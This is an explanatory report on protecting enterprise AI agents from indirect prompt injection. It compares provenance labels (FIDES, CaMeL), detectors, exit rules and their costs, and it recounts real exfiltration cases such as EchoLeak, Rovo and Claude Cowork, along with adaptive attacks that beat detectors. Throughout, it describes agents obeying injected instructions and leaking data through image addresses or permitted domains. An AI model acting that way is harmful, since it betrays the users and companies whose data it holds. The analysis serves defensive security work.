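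Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that reached personal accounts in June 2026, applies stricter control by giving up live browsing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, the agent can browse only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves the company's network. An attacker's server therefore can't observe which page the agent chose, which closes the leak through known addresses.

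In exchange, users lose many of the features that make ChatGPT an agent. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists deep research, agent mode and file downloads as disabled, and search results may be out of date. OpenAI says the setting isn't meant for everyone. A support desk would probably lose less than a researcher, because most of its work uses the company's own records.

Connected apps remain a risk even in Lockdown Mode. In company-managed workspaces, the setting doesn't automatically disable every app, so administrators have to decide which ones may write data and who can see the result. OpenAI advises against letting an app write anything unless the company can confirm that an attacker won't see it.

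A good check also has to be in every product. Embrace The Red notes that OpenAI's earlier link check was missing from its macOS and iOS apps, and warns that a large company's developers may not all know such a check exists. Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

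## The case for checking where records come from

When the stranger's ticket about a double charge arrives, the ticketing system can record that it came through the public contact form. The attacker can't change that origin by rewording the ticket, whereas a filter has to judge afresh whether each new wording is malicious. Supporters of source integrity checks therefore want companies to rely on a record's origin rather than its wording.

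Knowing a record's source also helps when an agent sends out a message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent's environment permits email, an injected instruction can leak data in a plausible message. A company that knows the agent chose the recipient after reading a stranger's text can block that email but allow an identical one that an employee requested.

Some evidence supports this approach. In the *memorywire* comparison of clean-up methods, deleting every entry from an untrusted source worked far better than detecting suspicious content. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested several layers of defence. The most effective one checked only whether each document was on a list of approved files and ignored its content.

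### Writers, changes and approved sources

The simplest check is to make people log in before they can edit the refund manual, and to store the writer's name with each change. To detect changes made some other way, a company can use a hash, a short value computed from a file's contents that changes if even one character does. The company stores a page's hash when someone approves the page, and the indexing program computes the hash again before indexing the page to check that the two match.

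An attacker who can edit both the page and the stored hash can make them match. A digital signature prevents this, because only someone with the secret key can create a valid one. *RAGShield* (2026), a design for government document collections, keeps any document without a valid cryptographic attestation out of the index.

A company can also keep internal and external text in separate indexes. An agent that answers questions about refund policy would then search only the manual, so it couldn't repeat a customer's false statement as company policy. If an agent needs both kinds of text, the company can give each passage a trust label, which the indexing program has to keep with the passage when it splits the document.

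Hashes and signatures protect the manual much better than they protect the ticket queue. If an attacker breaks into the document server and adds an instruction to the manual, the page no longer matches its hash. The stranger's ticket, however, passes the check even though its author is untrusted, because it came through the proper form and nobody has altered it since.

A support desk couldn't operate if it blocked every untrusted author. The construction study had a milder form of this problem, because its list of approved files couldn't be used to tell a poisoned new document from a genuine new amendment. For a store that accepts text from anyone, an integrity check is most useful if it produces a label that limits what an agent may do after reading the record.

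### How labels restrict an agent

Information-flow control enforces such limits. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft. It gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of the people who may read it. The system then works in three steps:

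1. Label: when a tool returns data, a program labels it by source. A ticket is untrusted, and its readers are the customer and the support staff.
2. Propagate: anything derived from several pieces of data gets the strictest combination of their labels. Trusted and untrusted data together count as untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.
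3. Check: before a tool runs, an ordinary program compares the labels with the rule for that tool, and refuses the call if they don't satisfy it.

The model's output inherits the labels of everything in its context window, because nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced the output. This assumption is cautious, so even a harmless ticket from an untrusted source makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted.

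*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Microsoft, treats two rules as sufficient for most tools. The "trusted action" rule permits a call only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. The "permitted flow" rule permits sending data only if every recipient may read it. Actions with consequences, such as changing a password, must satisfy the first rule. Tools that send data out can satisfy either one, so an employee can deliberately have the agent send a confidential file to an outside lawyer, but an injected instruction can't make the agent do so.

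### A lead, all the accounts and a message

Suppose an employee asks a sales agent to read a new lead and suggest a next step. The lead contains an instruction to query all the company's accounts and email them to an outside address. The agent reads the lead and follows the instruction. Under the two rules, its requests would be treated as follows:

| What the agent asks to do | Decided in a trusted context? | Who may read the data | Result |
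|---|---|---|---|
| Open the lead | Yes, the employee asked for it | The sender and the sales staff | Allowed |
| Query all accounts | No, the agent has read the lead | The sales staff | Allowed if the company treats lookups as harmless, refused if large lookups need a trusted context |
| Email the accounts to the outside address | No | The sales staff | Refused, because it breaks both rules |
| Post a message in the sales team's chat | No | The sales staff | Allowed by the permitted flow rule |
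| Reply to the sender without having queried the accounts | No | The sender and the sales staff | Allowed by the permitted flow rule |

The program blocks the email without having to recognise an injection, and would also block it if the lead were harmless and the agent had made a mistake. If the employee had asked to compare the lead with all accounts, the query could go ahead, provided the agent planned it before reading the lead.

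The chat message is a weak point. Zenity's phishing attack on Slack worked through messages like this. In their tests, Costa and colleagues also let agents send some Slack messages after reading untrusted text. The company could require a trusted context for chat messages too, but then an agent couldn't post its own summary of a lead it had read.

ForcedLeak would also be a problem for FIDES, which checks labels only before tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless by default. In ForcedLeak, the data left through an image in the agent's reply, without a tool call. To stop this, a company would have to treat displaying an outside image as sending data and apply the permitted flow rule to it.

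### Planning without reading

Under these rules, an agent that has read one ticket can't do much else. CaMeL, published by Google DeepMind in 2025, and FIDES avoid this by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions. They build on Willison's dual-LLM pattern from 2023, in which one model plans and calls tools while a second, quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text.

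*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. In the paper's example, the program reads the messages in a chat channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob a message about a meeting. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.

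An instruction hidden in the channel can't add a step to this program, because the planning model never receives it. But it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. CaMeL therefore also needs its labels, which let the interpreter check whether the address came from an untrusted source and, if so, refuse to send the message.

FIDES plans one step at a time. It stores untrusted results under names such as "email 1" and shows the planning model only the names. The model can pass a stored email to another tool without reading it. If the next step depends on the email's contents, the model can either open the text, which makes its context untrusted, or send the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers. A yes-or-no answer to "Does this email request a meeting?" gives an attacker one bit of influence, which a company may decide to accept.

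*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) loosens the separation further. A subagent may call tools, and the labels restrict its calls only after it has read untrusted data.

### What the labels stop and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. An ordinary agent carried out 152 injected tasks, while FIDES carried out none with its label checks on. With the checks off, FIDES carried out 21, because the planning model could open hidden text and continue working. The counts exclude cases the researchers thought the benchmark had misjudged, including attacks that only changed the wording of a text.

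The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers labelled a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. The guarantee depends on correct labels, and a real company doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use.

The checks also stopped the agent from completing many legitimate tasks. These are the completion rates without attacks:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
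|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

When each group is weighted by its number of tasks, average completion falls from about 82% to 41% for the ordinary agent and to 52% for FIDES. On the travel tasks, FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent because GPT-4o had difficulty working with text hidden from it. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

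A better model can't fix all the banking failures, because many of those tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and label checks exist to prevent that. A support desk has the same problem when a customer's ticket determines which action the agent should take.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's performance vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent. But when Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reran it with GPT-4o-mini in *AGENTSYS*, it stopped every attack and completed only 30.0% of tasks, compared with 63.5% for an undefended agent. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and CaMeL requires a model that can write a correct program without seeing the data.

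*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with newer models on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 points with the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The label-based rules were turned off in these tests, so the drops come only from separating planning from reading. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), turning those rules on halved CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the rules on, the drop for current models is therefore probably larger than 13.4 points.

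Kolluri and colleagues think such comparisons are unfair to label-based systems, because many real agents ask for approval before every action with consequences. They counted approvals on AgentDojo with agents running o3-mini. An ordinary agent needed about 48 over all the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. The ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks without any approval, FIDES finished 50.1%, and PRUDENTIA, a version that tells the planning model about the labels and rules, finished 59.1%. Needing fewer approvals is a real advantage, because the testers in Anthropic's study rarely refused a dangerous command.

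PRUDENTIA also lets a person endorse a piece of text, which means relabelling it as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the employee can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But the endorsement also covers any injection in the email. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose plans can endorse data. Two of 1,296 attempted attacks on it succeeded, and both relied on an endorsement.

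In tests on simulated GitLab issues, between 14.6% and 29.2% of attacks diverted an ordinary agent, depending on the model. None diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. However, the agent only had to post a comment or upvote an issue, so it never had to read the text, as it would if it were answering tickets.

Some of the lost work may be recoverable. Nikolaou and colleagues check a CaMeL plan before any tool runs. If a path through the plan would break a rule, the planning model gets a description of that path and can try again. In one example, a plan to disconnect a computer from the network lacks the required approval, and the planning model can add the approval step.

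### Returning only the requested fields

Wen and colleagues' AgentSys keeps raw text away from the main agent without tracking labels. Before calling a tool, the main agent specifies the fields it wants, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the tool's output and returns those fields, and the system discards the rest of the worker's context.

Checking where records come from matters most in long tasks, because an injection that arrives early stays in the context and can influence every later decision. In undefended tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the injection arrived with the first result and 15.4% when it arrived with the second.

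A worker can call further tools. If one of those calls could change something, a second model checks it against the user's request without seeing the raw text. If the second model rejects the call, another model removes suspected instructions from the text and the worker tries again. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys reduced attack success from 30.7% to 0.78%. When there were no attacks, it completed 64.4% of tasks, slightly more than an undefended agent. Isolation alone reduced attack success to 2.19%, but completion fell to 56.1%.

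AgentSys keeps more of the agent's usefulness than CaMeL in these tests, but offers no comparable guarantee. As with the extraction method for sanitising records, a text field can still contain an instruction. The main agent checks only that the worker's answer is valid JSON, a standard data format. It doesn't enforce the list of fields, so a hijacked worker can add extra fields. The second model checks only the workers' tool calls, so an instruction that reaches the main agent can trigger unchecked actions.

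### Where labels fail

Labels protect a company only as long as they stay attached to the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a Slack message summarising job applicants. The applicant database contained an injection. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

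They fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately, with the labels attached to the data. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, average attack success was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the fix. The newest models had little to gain, since without a defence GPT-5.5 resisted all of these attacks and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%.

In the construction study, the RAG system, LightRAG, lost track of sources during indexing. It stores passages along with descriptions of the things they mention and how those things are related. The list of approved files blocked passages from unlisted documents but not the descriptions extracted from them, and every remaining successful attack came through those descriptions. When the researchers left a genuine amendment off the list, its wording still reached the model in 14 of 16 cases. For the same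 reason, any summary a support agent writes has to keep the label of the ticket it is based on.

Even with correct labels, an attacker may be able to influence which part of a plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The design retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Its planner has to prepare for many situations, such as a cookie notice that the agent must click away. An attacker can make an advertisement look like a cookie notice, and the agent then clicks it as planned and opens the attacker's website. Similarly, a plan that opens a refund form whenever a ticket requests a refund lets the customer choose which part runs, so the refund still needs its own check.

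Compromised insiders are a problem for every check based on origin. An employee who raises the refund limit in the manual, or an attacker using that employee's account and signing key, produces a correctly signed page with a trusted label. *RAGShield* is designed to handle such insiders by comparing numerical claims across sources. If k sources give a figure, it is meant to tolerate ⌊(k − 1)/2⌋ compromised ones, or two out of five. But the system picks the value backed by the most trust, so this limit holds only if the sources are about equally trusted. A support desk with a single refund manual has nothing to compare it with.

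## Does the work grow with the number of records or the number of exits?

One argument for output validation is that it should scale better than sanitising records. To sanitise its records, a company has to check every one it holds, and the number keeps rising. Output validation needs a few rules for each agent, and the same rules apply whether the agent searches a thousand tickets or five million.

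### Five million records and 50 injections

Suppose the support desk stores 5 million records, and 50 of them contain an injection. Its detector catches 98% of injections and has a false-positive rate of 0.5%, so it wrongly flags one harmless record in 200. These figures are invented. The detector would sort the records like this:

| | Injected | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 49 | About 25,000 |
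| Not flagged | 1 | About 4,975,000 |

The share of flags that are real is

49 / (49 + 25,000) ≈ 0.2%,

or about one in 500. If a person needs two minutes to check each flag, the review takes about 835 hours, or five months of full-time work. The missed record stays in the store and can take effect every time an agent reads it.

A detector that caught all 50 injections would barely change the 0.2%, because nearly all the flags come from harmless records. For half the flags to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, calling it the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, thought the field still had no clear idea how low a false alarm rate needs to be.

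The invented rate of one injection in 100,000 records is close to one measured on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or one in 124,000, though few of these were hostile. The GitHub census found one attack per 3.3 million items. At that rate, the store would contain only one or two attacks, and an even smaller share of flags would be correct.

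New records add a steady but manageable amount of work. If 5,000 arrive each day, the detector wrongly flags 25 of them, which takes 50 minutes to review. The backlog takes more work, and it may need to be scanned again. *RAG Hardening*, a set of notes for practitioners, recommends rescanning the stored corpus periodically as classifiers improve. A company would also want to rescan when a new attack pattern appears. Reviewers could skip records they had already cleared, unless the new pattern cast doubt on the earlier decision. If the detectors mostly flag the same records, each rescan would therefore add fewer than 25,000 flags to review.

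### How often real detectors are wrong

To measure false positives, Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, replayed the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo and τ-bench without any attack. Every output was therefore harmless, and any flag was an error. The table applies the rates of six of the 15 detectors on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, to the 5 million records:

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | False flags in 5 million records | Hours of review |
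|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) and Wolf Defender | 0% | Up to about 10,000 | Up to about 330 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.7% | 35,000 | 1,170 |
| Sheltron | 4.4% | 220,000 | 7,300 |
| PIGuard | 11.0% | 550,000 | 18,300 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 66.9% | 3.3 million | 111,500 |

The top row is above zero because Liu had only 1,533 harmless outputs. A detector that flags none of them could still wrongly flag about 0.2% of harmless records, or 10,000 in a store this size. Few benchmarks are large enough to measure the false-flag rates that matter at this scale.

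A false-positive rate of 0.5% is therefore plausible for a good detector, but expecting it to catch 98% of injections is optimistic. With its threshold set to allow 1% false positives, Horizon-Labs caught every injection on τ-bench, 82.2% on AgentDojo and 37.7% on BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code. At a detection rate of 82.2%, the desk would be left with nine live injections instead of one.

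Tickets may also produce more false flags than τ-bench's database records. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that had an F1 above 0.98 in ordinary tests, yet it flagged nearly a third of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. It scored many of these as near-certain attacks, so a stricter threshold didn't solve the problem. A software company's customers often ask about passwords, permissions and AI features. Shire and Kim also calculated that 89.3% of the detector's flags would be right if one input in ten were an attack, but only 7.0% if one in a thousand were. The same arithmetic gives less than 0.1% at one in 100,000.

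Searching for exact phrases produces far fewer false alarms. Khodayari and colleagues searched the open web for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Of the pages that matched, 48% contained a real injection, although injections were as rare there as in the invented store. Fewer than one in 100,000 of the pages searched was a false match. They also grouped near-identical matches so that reviewers could judge a whole group at once, which helped because 54 templates accounted for 95% of the confirmed injections. But a phrase search misses any attack that uses different words, and nobody knows how many injections this one missed.

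### The price of a scan

Computing cost isn't what makes record sanitisation hard to scale. At 500 tokens per record, one scan of the store covers 2.5 billion tokens. At the prices OpenAI listed in September 2026, the input would cost:

| Model | Price per million input tokens | One scan |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | $0.10 | $250 |
| gpt-6-sol | $2 | $5,000 |
| gpt-6-astra | $10 | $25,000 |

The instructions sent with each record could double these amounts, though OpenAI also has a half-price tier. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, checking the flags costs about $33,000, more than a hundred times the cost of the cheapest scan.

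Prices are also falling quickly. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by roughly 80% in July, to $0.20 per million input tokens. Before the cut, the same scan would have cost about $2,500. A company can therefore afford to rescan its whole store every week, if it can handle the records that get flagged.

### Reducing the review

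A second model can check the flags before a person does. The best measurement of this comes from a check on agents' actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking, followed by a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The second stage reduced the false-positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate on 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data from 1.8% to 5.7%.

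If triage worked equally well on records, it would cut the false flags from 25,000 to about 1,200 and the review from five months to one week. The company would catch 47 injections instead of 49. Running the most expensive model on all the flagged records would cost about $125.

A second model may work less well for triaging records. Anthropic's second stage never sees tool outputs, which keeps injected text away from it, but a model that triages records has to read the suspicious text and could fall for the injection. Strong models also raise false alarms. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-positive rate of the frontier models, and it still flagged 3.77% to 4.84% of harmless web pages. At that rate, about the same 1,200 flags would remain if the two models made unrelated mistakes, but a record that misled the first detector may well mislead the second.

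The extra injections that triage lets through are unlikely to be weaker than the rest. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested two widely used detectors and found that the attacks they missed succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, compared with 37% to 46% for those they caught.

If the detector scans only what agents retrieve, its work grows with the number of queries. If the desk handles 200 queries a day and each retrieves five passages, the detector checks 1,000 passages and wrongly flags five, even if the store holds 10 million records. Its flags may also be right more often, because attackers write injections to be retrieved, so injections may be more common among retrieved passages than in the store as a whole. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues more generally that checking only at important decision points can raise the share of real attacks among the things checked.

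The drawback is that each false flag now interrupts someone waiting for an answer. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 5.7% on legitimate retrievals with its full set of defences. That rate would interrupt 11 queries a day at this desk. Most of the paper's false positives involved text that resembled instructions, such as technical documentation.

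The company could also skip the review and remove every flagged record from the agent's search index, while leaving the originals for staff to read. The agent would lose only 0.5% of the old tickets and could usually find a similar one. But the missing tickets would mostly be about certain subjects, and someone would have to answer the 25 new tickets that the detector wrongly flags each day.

These methods can keep the review under 835 hours and stop it from doubling when the store doubles in size. None of them finds the injections that the detector missed.

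### What grows at the exits

The support agent can have eight kinds of exit, from image addresses to outside tools. A rule that blocks images from unapproved domains applies equally to every record, including tickets not yet written. The company doesn't have to update it when attackers change their wording.

The number of rules grows with the number of agents and connectors instead. Thirty agents with eight exits each have 240 combinations to check. Shared proxies like Stripe's keep this manageable because many agents can share one rule. But each new connector may need its own rule, and according to the write-up of Bullen's talk, such protections decay unless a company keeps enforcing them. In a 2026 talk published by Conffab, a speaker from raxIT, a security company that sells help with this problem, said that breaking the lethal trifecta by hand is feasible for one or two agents but becomes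 a problem with hundreds or thousands, because each agent needs different restrictions and these change over time.

Exceptions accumulate too. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules allowed any Python or Node program, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether.

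These developers manage their own settings, and a company can stop support staff from doing the same. But people add exceptions because the checks get in their way, and a support desk's checks will get in the way too. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, gave all 550 employees an automated check so that the company would no longer depend on command allowlists maintained by hand.

Approving replies can take as much time as reviewing records. If an employee spends one minute approving each of 200 replies a day, approvals take 833 hours over 250 working days, almost exactly the time needed to review all the flags from the 5 million records. The desk has to spend these approval hours every year, and they double if the number of replies doubles.

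Both kinds of review are also unreliable. When only one flag in 500 is real, a person checking them could easily become as careless as the testers in Anthropic's study, so some of the 49 injections that the detector caught might stay in the store.

Automated checks on actions can avoid some of this work. When Claude Code's check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. The system involves a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

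But a check that judges whether an action looks suspicious has the same base-rate problem as a check on records. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that look for hijacked agents in logs of their tool calls. When 2% of sessions contained an attack, one fairly accurate detector raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model, did little better, with 9.6% of its alerts correct. That 2% is 2,000 times the share of injected records in the invented store.

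A fixed rule, such as one that limits each session to one customer's account, is no less accurate when attacks are rare, because it doesn't depend on an estimate of how likely an attack is. Its drawback is the legitimate work it blocks, which depends on how often employees need something it forbids.

### One missed record or one broken rule

The two defences also fail in different ways. Suppose the detector misses each of the 50 injections with a probability of 2%, independently of the others, and a company that relies on an exit rule instead has a 2% chance that the rule is broken. On average, one injection gets past each defence, since 50 × 0.02 = 1. But the averages hide very different risks:

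| | Detector on records | Rule at the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one injection gets through | 1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64% | 2% |
| Number that typically get through when the defence fails | One or two | All 50 |

The company with the detector will probably have a small hole somewhere, while the company with the exit rule will probably have none. But if the exit rule fails, every stored injection that uses that exit can steal data at once. The expired domain in ForcedLeak was a failure of this kind. Fixing the rule once closes the hole for every record, whereas a company that finds a missed injection has to update its detector, rescan its records and deal with the new flags.

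The detector's misses are unlikely to be independent. If an attacker submits the same text in 50 tickets, the detector will probably catch all of them or none. Liu found that detectors missed whole types of attack. On BIPIA, PIGuard, which its developers had trained on examples from that benchmark, caught 93% of injections that asked for an unrelated, harmless task. The next best detector caught 39%, and the others at most 20%. If attackers favour a type that a company's detector misses, nearly all 50 injections could remain after the scan, and a rescan with the same detector wouldn't find them.

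## Which checks hold when attackers adapt?

Most benchmark scores for sanitisers come from attacks written without a particular filter in mind. A real attacker who suspects that the support desk runs a filter can reword the double-charge ticket until it gets through, and one who suspects a URL check can look for an address that the check misreads. Researchers have tried both, but they have measured rewording attacks far more systematically than attacks on URL checks.

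### Detectors and sanitisers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, two of which mainly target jailbreaks. Every attack followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, tries them on the defended system, keeps those that came closest to working, and uses the results to write the next batch. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

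- Gradient methods calculate from the model's internals which changes to the text should help.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second model to write attacks.
- Genetic search has a language model rewrite the best candidates.
- More than 500 people attacked the defences by hand in an online competition.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to succeed and put few limits on computing power. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the 12 defences, but most ended up above 90%. The rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% to 96%. Two defences, putting markers in the text and repeating the user's request after it, had each kept the success rate of fixed attacks as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks beat both more than 95% of the time.

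Detectors did little better. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against ProtectAI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office notes, such as one announcing a new company policy that made the attacker's action a routine step. A detector strict enough to catch such a note would also flag many real ones, which would be unworkable for a help desk with 5 million records.

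These tests gave the attacker a lot of help, because the search could use the detector's confidence score after every attempt to tell whether it was getting closer to evading detection. The study shows that detectors fail against adaptive attacks, but it doesn't show that allowlists or systems like CaMeL and FIDES hold up, because it didn't test them.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that, in an earlier study, Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight indirect-injection defences they tested, each more than half the time.

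Reported results are better for some newer filters. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removes passages unrelated to the user's question. Its developers tested it against an attacker who knew the whole algorithm and planted two on-topic passages at opposite ends of a document. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on one dataset and 23.2% on another. But the developers were testing their own filter, against a single attack design, on the old Llama 3.1 model. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that a determined outsider would succeed more often.

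### Current models under the same pressure

In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, applied this kind of attack to current models. Sixteen attacking agents worked in eight teams, shared notes, and could see each other's best attempts. They had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios, in which the target model was using tools for a user. The strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, got these results:

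| Target model | Scenarios broken within 150 attempts | Scenarios broken within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |

Attack success depended heavily on the attacker's skill. Weaker attacking models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, broke at most 3.3% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. Attacks on a fixed defence are therefore likely to improve each time a stronger model comes out.

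The table may overstate the danger, because the attacker only had to trigger a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. A model that logs someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor might still refuse to email out a customer list.

The models also ran without any outside filter, so these results don't update the figures for detectors. In a small side test, Kurakin and colleagues left Google's filters on. GLM-5.3, attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash, succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. That rate is low, but the attacker was weaker and had few attempts.

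### Can an attacker test a private system?

Defenders can reply that no outsider gets 320 scored attempts at a company's internal agent. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) notes that attackers can plant content but can't control whether or when an agent reads it. The outsider who files the double-charge ticket doesn't see the detector's score or the agent's tool calls, and may never learn whether the injection had any effect.

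Such an attacker has to develop the text on some other system and hope that it also works on the target. *CounterSteer* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how often it does, based on records of a contest in which teams attacked an email assistant. When a team sent the same text to two different models behind the same defence, an attack that beat one model also beat the other 14.3% of the time. The rate ranged from 4.5% to 38.9% depending on the defence.

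Even so, a ticket form lets the stranger send more than one text. If each of ten different texts had an independent 14.3% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be

1 − (1 − 0.143)^10 ≈ 79%.

If each malicious ticket had a 4.5% chance of success, an attacker who filed ten would have a 37% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes the attempts are independent, which probably overstates the attacker's chances, but an attacker can file ten tickets in an afternoon without any feedback.

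Open ticket forms make it easier for an attacker to test injections. If the agent answers tickets automatically, the attacker can ask for something harmless, such as a particular phrase in the reply, and see whether the agent obeys. Making 150 attempts over a month would add only five tickets a day to a desk that receives 5,000. Limiting tickets per sender would help, although the attacker could use many addresses.

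Attackers can do some of their testing without touching the company's systems. Anyone can download detectors such as PIGuard and read their confidence scores, which is the feedback that Nasr and colleagues used to guide their search. If the company uses a commercial agent platform, the attacker may be able to open an account on it too. Noma and Zenity developed their Salesforce attacks on their own systems.

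This argument is strongest for tickets that only an employee's agent reads, weeks later, and whose sender gets no answer. Attackers can then tell that an attack worked only by receiving data. Blocking the routes by which data can leave therefore also protects the detector, because it removes the feedback attackers would use to improve the injected text.

### A short history of failed exit checks

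*EchoLeak* (2025) analyses an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. An outsider sent an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot's reply leaked the data through an image address, as in ForcedLeak.

Microsoft had three defences: a classifier to detect injections, a filter that removed outside links from replies, and a browser policy that blocked images from unapproved domains. The attacker's email got past the classifier. The link filter missed a less common way of writing a link, and the browser policy allowed a Microsoft Teams address that would fetch an image from other domains.

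Aim Security reported the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw in January 2025, and Willison (2025) noted in June that the fix was out. By then, Willison had seen the same kind of leak in a dozen products. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Microsoft found no evidence of real attacks.

In January 2026, researchers leaked a user's files from Claude Cowork by uploading them through Anthropic's own domain, which the filter permitted. The attack needed no bug in the filter, because the filter checked which domain received the files but not whose account, and anyone can open an account on that domain. Anthropic couldn't remove the domain without breaking the product, so a lasting fix has to tie uploads to the user's own account.

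In mid-2026, CPO Magazine described another leak from Copilot, called SearchLeak, which started with a malicious link. Microsoft converted Copilot's output to plain text so that the browser wouldn't load images in it. But the browser could load an image while Copilot was still working on its answer, before the conversion finished. The image address pointed to Bing's image search, which Microsoft's policy allowed, and Bing passed the data on by fetching the attacker's address.

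Atlassian's agent Rovo can search support tickets in Jira and documents in Confluence. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a file containing an injection and asks Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo then adds the contents of tickets and documents to a web address and opens it without asking for approval. The injection could equally be stored in a support ticket.

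Rovo's tool for opening web pages accepted any address, including ones the agent had just generated. Administrators could turn off web search for the whole organisation, but the agent could still open pages. A user who returned to the chat saw a normal list of suggested ticket changes. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May 2026, and Atlassian hadn't fixed it when PromptArmor published its findings more than two months later.

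### ReLeak

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, December 2026) describes three more ways to get data out of Copilot. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which sells protection for AI agents and had bought Aim Security after EchoLeak. Each attack again began with an email that the victim didn't have to open, and took effect when the victim next asked Copilot an ordinary question.

- Images: Copilot put the data in an image address, and Bing fetched the image from the attacker's server.
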